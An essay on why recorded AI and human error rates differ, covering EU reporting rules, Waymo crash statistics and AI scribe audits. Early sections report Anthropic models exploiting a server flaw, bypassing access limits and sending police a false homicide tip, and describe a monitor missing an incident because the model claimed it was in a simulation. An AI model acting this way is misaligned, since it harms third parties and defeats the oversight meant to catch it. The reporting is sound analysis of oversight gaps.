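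Anthropic's researchers could also rerun parts of the work. They restarted a model from a chosen point in a transcript, changed the evidence and watched whether it acted differently. They also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of that evidence to see how it would interpret them on their own. A call centre may record its calls and an employer may log keystrokes, but neither has a written record of its workers' reasoning, and nobody can rerun a clerk's mistake with one figure on the invoice changed. By comparison, the hospitals that investigated 17 of 48 events had very little to work with.

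A log lists actions, but somebody still has to work out which of them were errors. In the security tests, the models were told to break into a fictional target on a closed network, but someone had misconfigured the network and it was connected to the internet. The same command could be a correct step in the exercise or an attack on a real company, and a reviewer couldn't tell which from the command alone.

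An AI error can be fully logged without being recorded as an error, and a large volume of logs makes this more likely. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a batch of transcripts in which models also had internet access. The company found this batch only while gathering files for the outside evaluator METR. It contained a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The transcript of that incident had been complete all along, but the incident was in no error record.

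The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. Software scanned them all for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (just under 2%) for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A review with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

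This search also looked for only one kind of failure. A filter for web addresses would have missed a transcript in which a model invented a statistic or misread a contract. Similarly, when a firm searches any large log for a particular problem, the errors it finds will be of that type, and the rest of the log will appear free of errors because nobody has read it.

A model's written reasoning can make an error harder to find. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim. Anthropic's own staff had also been too ready to believe the same claim. In July, the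 company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, based on the models' stated beliefs. By September, although the logs hadn't changed, it had concluded that the models had been interpreting the evidence in a way that suited the task, and it classed this as a fault of the model.

### Laws that require error reports from machines

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content by automated means to publish indicators of those systems' accuracy and "possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e)). Neither Article 15 nor Article 42 requires an error rate for human moderators. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to disclose how many moderators they employ, what qualifications and languages the moderators have, and what training and support the company gives them. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received about moderation decisions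 and how many decisions they reversed, and these figures cover decisions by both people and machines.

A reader of these reports can therefore learn that, say, 4% of the removals made by a platform's software are wrong, but can't find a comparable figure for human moderators. This difference in publication doesn't mean that platforms find a larger share of the software's errors than of human errors, and the published rate may well be too low. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't define "accuracy", and the people who measure it normally share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring. If the rulebook misstates the policy, the software and its auditors will make the same mistake and the audit will record no error. A platform could instead base its figure on successful complaints, but many people whose posts it wrongly removes never complain.

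Public records do not always show which decisions a machine made. Platforms report moderation totals in periodic reports and individual decisions in a public database. Earlier studies found that Facebook, Instagram and X described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their reports but did not mark the matching database entries as fully automated. The European Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025 to make the reports comparable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use them, together with 630 million database entries from eight large platforms, and found that all eight still had problems with consistency and completeness. The database entries do not include or identify the post concerned, so outside researchers cannot judge whether the decision was right.

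The EU AI Act contains two further duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of logging events automatically. Article 73 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Most everyday errors fall outside both duties. Article 12 does not require anyone to read the logs, and serious incidents are events such as deaths, major damage or breaches of fundamental rights. The logging duty is also too new to have had much effect on error statistics. It was originally due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

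Some countries have similar rules for particular industries, such as the American crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles. These rules probably reveal some AI errors that companies would otherwise keep private, but the hospital findings suggest their effect may be limited. Hospitals also had legal duties, sometimes with money at stake, and met them in only a third of cases in the inspector general's sample.

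### AI errors that escaped notice

AI errors can surface late even at a company with complete logs and a strong reason to search them, as Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that its models took on real websites during tests and everyday work inside the company. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

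The sensitive form was a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website had given no description of the killer. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

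Both Anthropic and the police site had held a record of this error since July. But nobody treats spam as an error by an identifiable worker, and nobody at the police department had reason to connect it with an AI company. It was recorded as an AI error only when Anthropic came forward. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, but the number of cases that nobody has found is unknown. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests that it did not yet trust the monitoring to do so. It also withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and left out some details of each case, so an outsider counting these errors would have to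 rely on the company's own description.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) covered the error on the day it was disclosed, and national news organisations did too. A person who sent a vague false tip that ended up in a spam folder would be very unlikely to get the same coverage. No count of AI errors included this error until October, when it probably became better known than any human false tip that year.

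### Public databases of AI incidents

Press coverage also determines much of what public databases contain. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that has collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020, including 279 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. Hoffmann (2025), who used the database for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that its mix of incidents does not necessarily match what happens in the world. Because it depends on journalism, it overrepresents striking cases and those connected to current debates. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents what she calls integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage because of where and how people use it. Other harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely happen as separate incidents and so hardly appear.

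There are other reasons the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate. An entry may cover a single event or a news story that combines many. Reporters often cannot tell which AI model was behind a product. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that most collections of AI incidents, including this one, do not state how much of a task the AI system was doing by itself when something went wrong. As with the fake legal citations, the total amount of work by which to divide the number of errors is also unknown.

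The AI Incident Database has no equivalent for human errors. It only includes events that involved an AI system, so it excludes a misdiagnosis by a doctor working alone, however much harm resulted. It therefore contains no evidence about whether people would have done better at the same tasks.

Errors caught before they do harm are especially likely to go unrecorded. Srivastava and Sah contrast aviation, which has a long-established confidential system for reporting near misses, with AI in healthcare and content moderation, where such reporting is less standardised. If a doctor corrects an AI system's wrong suggestion before acting on it, the error won't appear in the system's record unless the software keeps her correction and somebody counts it. The doctor is doing for the AI system what the supervisor in the invoice firm did for her clerk.

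AI software that counts as a medical device is covered by a reporting system designed for equipment that visibly breaks. In the US, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. Staff can easily tell that an infusion pump has stopped, but a program that overlooks a tumour on a scan still runs normally. If the radiologist overlooks the tumour too, nobody has any reason to file a report. When the tumour is found a year later, the hospital may blame the disease, the radiologist or the software. In the inspector general's study, a fifth of the harm events that hospitals missed were ones that staff could not distinguish from the patient's illness, and there is little reason to think they would do better with a scan misread by software. Having few fault reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI device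 is accurate.

### Which stages favour recording AI errors

The clearest advantage of AI systems is that they leave a record of their work. A firm that doubts its error records can have someone check a thousand of an AI system's past tasks, chosen at random, provided it kept the logs. It can do the same for a clerk's invoices, but not for most of what a nurse says to patients or a manager decides in a corridor. The firm can therefore often estimate the AI system's true rate of common errors, even if the recorded rate is badly wrong. Random samples are likely to miss rare errors, however. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, so a random sample of a million would have had only about a 1.5% chance of including any of them.

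Human errors are probably easier to notice as they happen, at least where people work alongside others. Hospital staff evidently knew about some of the events they left out, because they had recorded them as complications. Nobody was watching when Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the police form. An AI system can also do far more work in a day than anyone could read, so people tend to see a smaller share of its work as a firm uses it more. Automatic monitors make up for some of this, but few organisations have measured how much.

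Developers can apply a much broader definition of error to AI than employers or hospitals apply to people. A report by Anthropic listed its models' use of link-shortening services to get around a download limit as an unintended action. An employee who did the same would not appear in any employer's error statistics, and hospitals have left out even events that contributed to deaths. Medicine has had a long time to develop categories, such as "known complication", that exempt events from reporting, while AI developers have not developed such categories, at least not yet. But Anthropic is under close public scrutiny and has staff whose job is to look for misbehaviour. A firm that buys an AI system to process invoices may record only the errors that customers complain about, as it does for its clerks.

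Publication favours AI errors over human errors almost everywhere, because laws, databases and journalists single out AI errors. But publication is the last stage of recording, so it can only make errors more visible after somebody has found them.

The way errors are attributed can distort the count in either direction. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models then attacked real systems. Anthropic holds that the models should have behaved better regardless, so it is fair to count an AI error, but the headline doesn't mention the human error that made it possible. The reverse happens when an employee pastes a chatbot's answer into a report without saying so. The employer has no log of the conversation, and if the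 answer is wrong, the mistake counts as the employee's.

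## Are driverless cars still worse once crashes are counted alike?

Driverless taxis are probably the best-documented case of machines and people doing the same job under different recording rules. In the US, the companies that run them must report crashes to a federal database, while most crashes by human drivers enter official statistics only if the police write a report. Waymo's driverless taxis had 83% more crashes per mile than human drivers or 68% fewer, depending on which of its crash reports one counts.

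### Who has to report what

The federal rule is the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced in 2021, mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact between an automated car and something else if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning left into a parking lot.

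Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than a set amount of damage, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many don't report even these crashes, sometimes to avoid a higher insurance premium. In a 2023 study for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues used police records, insurance data and a national telephone survey to estimate that more than half of American crashes are never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo's safety page, which relies on the study, gives the unreported share of crashes that only damage property as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another.

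A company with a driverless fleet is much less able than a human driver to leave a crash unreported. Its cars' sensors register most contacts, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to report.

### The Insurance Institute's recount

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published a study that tried to count the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers in the same way. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 federal records of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were updates or reports of the same crash by a second company, and removing these duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event did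 not amount to a crash. They dropped two more that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

The researchers then read the companies' written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. They answered yes, no or maybe. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. An airbag deployment always counted as a yes. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was usually not enough on its own. The researchers counted 80 yeses and 79 maybes, together 22% of the 736 incidents. Five of the six head-on crashes qualified, compared with only 7 of the 94 incidents in which a vehicle was reversing.

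The researchers calculated a crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes in state databases and federal mileage estimates, covering the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo was the only company to publish the mileage needed for a comparison, and its cars had covered about 50 million miles without a driver.

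| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Only the middle row is Teoh and colleagues' own result. The other two rows come from dividing their counts by the same mileage.

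Cummings (2024) made the comparison in the top row, setting Waymo's federal crash reports from California against a national rate of police-reported crashes, and concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, show how such a figure arises. Waymo reported 16.5 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while American police recorded 4.10 per million miles nationally. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, but their objection is sound, because Waymo's count includes scrapes that would never have entered the police count.

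### How far the 68% can be trusted

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their coding was subjective. They classed 64 of the 372 incidents as reportable. For Waymo's rate to match the human one, about 203 would have to have been reportable, so the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected about 139 of the other 308.

The researchers also checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which they found in 16% of the incidents coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". The percentages rise in the expected order, and the researchers infer that, if anything, they counted too many of the automated cars' crashes. That looks doubtful, because the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 incidents. This brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they judged reportable. If the same percentages held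 for Waymo's driverless cars, the police would have been involved in about 83 incidents, or 1.7 per million miles. That rate is still 59% below the human rate, and it may be too high, because police can attend a crash without writing a report that enters the state's data.

A second reading of the federal reports also suggests that Waymo's crash rate is lower than people's. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. The model classified 26.8% of a similar set of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count were raised in proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower than people's.

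Both readings depend on what the companies chose to write. Jang found that the accounts often omit facts that the same report records in another field. The model classified 20 of 112 airbag crashes as not reportable, and in all 20 the written account omitted the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting any airbag deployment noted in the federal data.

The companies' wording can also affect which car appears to have hit the other. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the written accounts. This weakens the IIHS study's finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did. That finding rests on two crashes, and the researchers used the written accounts to decide which car had hit the other.

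Jang therefore used the points of contact, which show whether a car hit the vehicle in front or was hit from behind. In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.12. For human drivers the ratio is 1. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, and it holds even if companies report more crashes than people do, provided companies report both kinds equally fully. It would be misleading if automated cars braked so abruptly that they got hit more often, but Jang found no sign of that in the data.

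Rear-end crashes can also help check whether the coding missed crashes, because being hit from behind depends mostly on the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, though the difference could be due to chance. If other drivers really hit Waymo's cars from behind as often as anyone else's, and the coding had wrongly removed 40% of all Waymo's comparable crashes, restoring them would raise its rate from 1.28 to about 2.1 per million miles, roughly half the human rate. This assumption is harsh on Waymo, since a car that brakes early and gently probably does get hit less.

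Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports. But a mileage error could explain the result only if the cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. Missing or misleading crash reports are a more realistic worry. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and that California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash.

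The IIHS researchers judged 35% of Cruise's incidents reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been worse, or the company may have reported fewer trivial ones. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, so their main result applies only to Waymo.

Of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes, 31 were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers Waymo's injury-crash rate, and that rate was 81% below the human one. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as those of occupied cars, and every crash of unknown severity had involved an injury, Waymo's rate would be about 0.58 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate of about 1.5.

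Jang uses a national sample of police-reported human crashes to estimate that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a fairly serious crash injures someone. Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question, because exposing fewer people to crashes is a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues note, however, that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

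Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure means very little because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may be due to unequal recording. Police around San Francisco seem to record few minor crashes, since someone was injured in 53% of the human crashes in their data, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which are more likely to be recorded, was 76% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix, though these figures are based on only five Waymo crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix.

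The area also matters. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco, whereas the human rate of 2.40 crashes per million miles covers a region that includes Oakland. For San Francisco County alone, Kusano and colleagues use a police-reported rate of 5.86, based on passenger vehicles in 2022. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than that.

Nobody has been able to adjust for some remaining differences. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and there are no mileage figures by speed limit. The human crash rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls that rate too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. But it is the right standard for estimating how the number of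 crashes changes when a robotaxi replaces an average driver.

### Other ways to even up the count

Researchers can try to add the minor human crashes missing from the records instead of discarding minor robotaxi crashes. Kusano and colleagues did this for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles by scaling up local police figures with Blincoe's national estimates of unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 57% more in San Francisco. Across all locations they had 9% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

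A different estimate of human crashes completely changes the San Francisco result. Between 2016 and 2018, Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and their partners recorded 5.6 million miles driven in the city by ride-hailing drivers, in cars fitted with instruments that detect crashes. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data could not provide a suitable human crash rate for dense city streets, partly because they omit crashes that the police never record. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that the instrumented cars crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles. Measured against that rate, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 70% fewer crashes than human drivers.

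The instruments recorded about eleven crashes for every one in San Francisco's police figures. This is the closest available to a direct measurement of the crashes police data miss, but it probably overstates the gap. The study counted some kerb strikes and other events that did no damage and that Waymo would not have had to report. Its drivers were also a particular group, many of them in rented cars.

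General Motors and Cruise supported the research, and both stood to benefit from a high estimate of the human crash rate. Two sets of instruments gave different results for minor crashes, and Cruise built the statistical model that combined them. The results did not differ for the more serious crashes, of which there were 66, or about 12 per million miles.

Kusano and colleagues also left out Waymo crashes in which neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. This removed about half of the crashes, and Waymo's San Francisco crash rate went from 57% above the scaled-up human rate to 24% below it. They conclude that comparisons of all crashes, however minor, are inconclusive until someone can define the smallest human crash that counts. This seems right, because most of the disagreement is about bumps that hardly matter for safety.

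Insurance claims don't depend on who reports crashes to the police, because people who suffer a loss have a reason to file a claim. In a 2023 study with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues counted claims that insurers had paid or were likely to pay because the driver or company was liable. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same postal areas, and no injury claims. A later study of 25.3 million miles also found large reductions.

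These figures leave out crashes for which Waymo was not responsible, so they cover less than all crash involvement. Unequal recording also affects them, because two drivers may settle minor damage, such as a dented door, in cash without filing a claim, which hardly anyone could do with an empty robotaxi. Claims data therefore probably make Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

The remaining method is to count only crashes so severe that someone will almost certainly record them. Waymo does this on its safety page, using its own figures, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than average human drivers would have had in the same places, 82% fewer with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

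For the injury figure, Waymo raises the human crash count to account for unreported crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the airbag or serious-injury figures this way, which if anything favours human drivers. But the serious-injury figure could favour Waymo, because a Waymo crash counts only if the company has obtained a police report confirming how bad the injury was. The figure implies about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, so five more would cut the reduction from 95% to 86%.

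| What was compared | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate against people's |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would have reported (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million | 68% lower |
| Crashes with a police report on both sides (Kusano and colleagues) | 7.1 million | 55% lower |
| All crashes, human figures scaled up (Kusano and colleagues) | 7.1 million | 9% lower |
| All crashes, San Francisco, instrumented human cars (Kusano and colleagues) | 1.8 million | 70% lower |
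| Property-damage liability claims (Di Lillo and colleagues) | 3.8 million | 76% lower |
| Airbag deployments (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 82% lower |

These results are not independent, because they all use Waymo's mileage and most come from its own staff or partners. But the methods have different weaknesses, and the only one that didn't show a clear advantage for Waymo is the one most sensitive to trivial contacts. Waymo's cars therefore very likely crash roughly 50% to 80% less often than average human drivers on the same kinds of street.

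Even a measure of severity can mislead if it means different things for the two kinds of car. A tow usually suggests a bad crash, but a robotaxi may need one because of a cracked sensor cover. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of automated cars' serious crashes as of human drivers'. No reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

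### The rules since June 2025

NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They must report other crashes only if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. If another car lightly bumps a robotaxi, the company no longer has to report it, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* points out.

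The number of reports per mile will therefore fall even if the cars drive as before, so a graph that covers the periods before and after June 2025 will show a false improvement. The exceptions also keep minor crashes in the data when the automated car hit something but not when it was hit, so automated cars will seem to cause a larger share of their crashes than they used to.

The new $1,000 threshold only partly evens out crash reporting. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that companies will still report qualifying crashes more reliably than drivers do, because breaking the rule could hurt their business. Expensive sensors also push the damage from minor robotaxi crashes over $1,000.

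The amended order still does not require companies to report mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that without mileage data, the federal data are useful for spotting incidents but not for comparisons. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. They also warn that reading every account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

### One set of cameras for both kinds of driver

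A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anything appears in no crash database, and Streetsblog SF criticised the IIHS study for leaving out dangers of this kind. Austin's school district, however, has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, and they record any vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out, whether a person or software is driving. *When Training Fails* (2026) reports that the local television station KXAN counted at least 24 Waymo violations among more than 7,000 in the school year that began in August 2025.

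Waymo accounted for only 0.3% of the violations, but it also made up a tiny share of the traffic. Harris (2026) calculates that there was one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 other vehicles, a rate 65 times higher for Waymo. Comparing violations per vehicle is also unfair, because a robotaxi covers far more miles in a day than a typical private car.

Rates per mile allow a better comparison, though they can only be estimated very roughly. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025, so its 24 violations amount to about two per million miles. People drive about 9.4 billion miles a year on the Austin area's ordinary roads, according to the federal figures in the IIHS study. If the 7,000 violations took place over five to seven months, the human rate was between 1.3 and 1.8 per million miles. The true human rate on the streets the buses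 use must be higher, because the mileage is for the whole area and the district covers only part of it. Waymo's cars may have been somewhat better or somewhat worse than people at stopping for school buses, but nothing here suggests an advantage like the one they have in crashes.

Even when the same cameras record every violation, someone has to notice the ones that involve Waymos. Austin ISD told FOX 7 Austin that its bus drivers had not reported any of them (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district reviewed its footage for Waymo violations only after a Waymo passed a school bus in Georgia. Until then, they were a handful among thousands of violations, although the same software was responsible for every Waymo violation. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the fault, but the cameras recorded four more violations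 over the following weeks.

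## What happens when AI and human work is checked by the same method?

Austin's bus cameras film every driver the same way, whether a person or software is driving. Few workplaces have anything comparable, but researchers can make a similar comparison by having the same reviewers check human and AI work under the same rules, or by waiting for an outcome that reveals errors in both. They have done this for clinical notes, mammograms and software. AI systems wrote less accurate notes than people. Radiologists who used AI found a larger share of cancers than those who did not. AI-written code led to about as many known bugs as human-written code, but that result is the least certain because the researchers could count a bug only if somebody had tried to fix it.

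### An audit of three AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues audited three commercial scribes by running the same 142 consultations through each (*One note in three*, 2026). Most of the consultations were recordings or transcripts of simulated appointments in Britain and the US, and the researchers wrote another 40. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one wrote each note in two formats.

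An AI model then checked every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of mistake in eleven of the checks and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different companies compared each of these with the full note and transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 verified errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

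Some of these errors could hurt a patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. One patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

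The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many clinics would have supplied names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The share also depends on the mix of consultations, since 43.4% of notes on the British recordings contained a verified error, compared with 28.3% of those on the American appointments. Neither overall figure is an estimate for clinics in general.

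Few of the 618 records seem to be false. A doctor on the research team judged 20 of 21 sampled errors genuine, and an outside doctor judged 12 of 12 genuine. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 possible errors that the models had rated highly important but excluded from the count, and the doctors judged all 13 genuine. The models excluded 1,697 of the 2,014 possible errors they rated highly important. If all of those were genuine, the audit counted only about one in six highly important errors. However, the two doctors rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever had been flagged.

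Fox and his co-authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and had no outside funding. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that AI output needs checking, but they used none of Composo's products in the audit and published their prompts and results.

### How the review instruction changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewers. They had the stricter of the two models judge the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes again, under a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute a possible error if there was any defensible case for doing so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

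| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the number of verified errors from 121 to 1,023. Depending on the instruction, an honest auditor could report errors in about a quarter of these notes or in nearly all of them. Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. They also cite a study by Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a documentation software vendor. That team cut the share of notes with a flagged error from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation.

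A fair comparison needs the same instruction for AI and human notes, but that isn't always enough, because an instruction can affect some kinds of error far more than others. In the full audit, the models verified 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the possible fabrications, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. The lenient instruction narrowed these gaps considerably, and it raised the verified share for text under the wrong heading from 4.3% to 88.5%.

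If people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes, the choice of checking method can change which of them appears more accurate. Suppose that a doctor's notes contain 10 fabrications and 30 omissions, while an AI scribe's notes on the same patients contain 20 fabrications and 10 omissions. A reviewer who records 25% of fabrications and 6% of omissions will record about 4 errors for the doctor and 6 for the scribe. A reviewer who records 80% of both will record 32 for the doctor and 24 for the scribe. Each reviewer applies the same standard to the doctor and the scribe, but the two reviewers disagree about which made fewer errors.

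The choice of instruction also affected how the three scribes compared. Under the strict instruction, reviewers verified a share of possible errors about four and a half times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the largest gap was 1.2-fold, and two of the scribes switched places in the ranking.

The audit can't show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors, because it included no notes written by people. Fox and colleagues point out that anyone who adds human notes would have to count the errors in them with the same instrument.

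### AI notes and human notes under blinded review

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human notes on 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties. The recordings came from the files of Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe. Suki's software wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist who had not been at the visit wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians from the same specialty then scored both notes without knowing who or what had written them.

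The reviewers found hallucinations (invented content) in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They also rated the AI notes slightly lower for accuracy (3.98 out of 5, against 4.13) but higher for thoroughness (4.22 against 3.80). Overall, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time.

Suki paid part of the publication fees, and all the authors disclosed commercial ties to the company. Because those ties give them a reason to favour the scribe, the finding on hallucinations is more believable. The ties also call for more caution about the reviewers' overall preference, as the study used Suki's own recordings and only one physician per specialty wrote the human notes. In obstetrics and gynaecology, both reviewers strongly preferred the human notes, and in cardiology both preferred the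 AI notes. Those results may reflect how the two physicians write notes more than how doctors in general do.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. Reviewers saw the two writers as "Model 1" and "Model 2", and a caption in the paper suggests that Model 1 was always the AI. If so, a reviewer who recognised the scribe's wordy style in one note could have identified all its other notes by the model number. Experiments that change only the label on a piece of work can measure how much knowing the writer affects reviewers' judgements.

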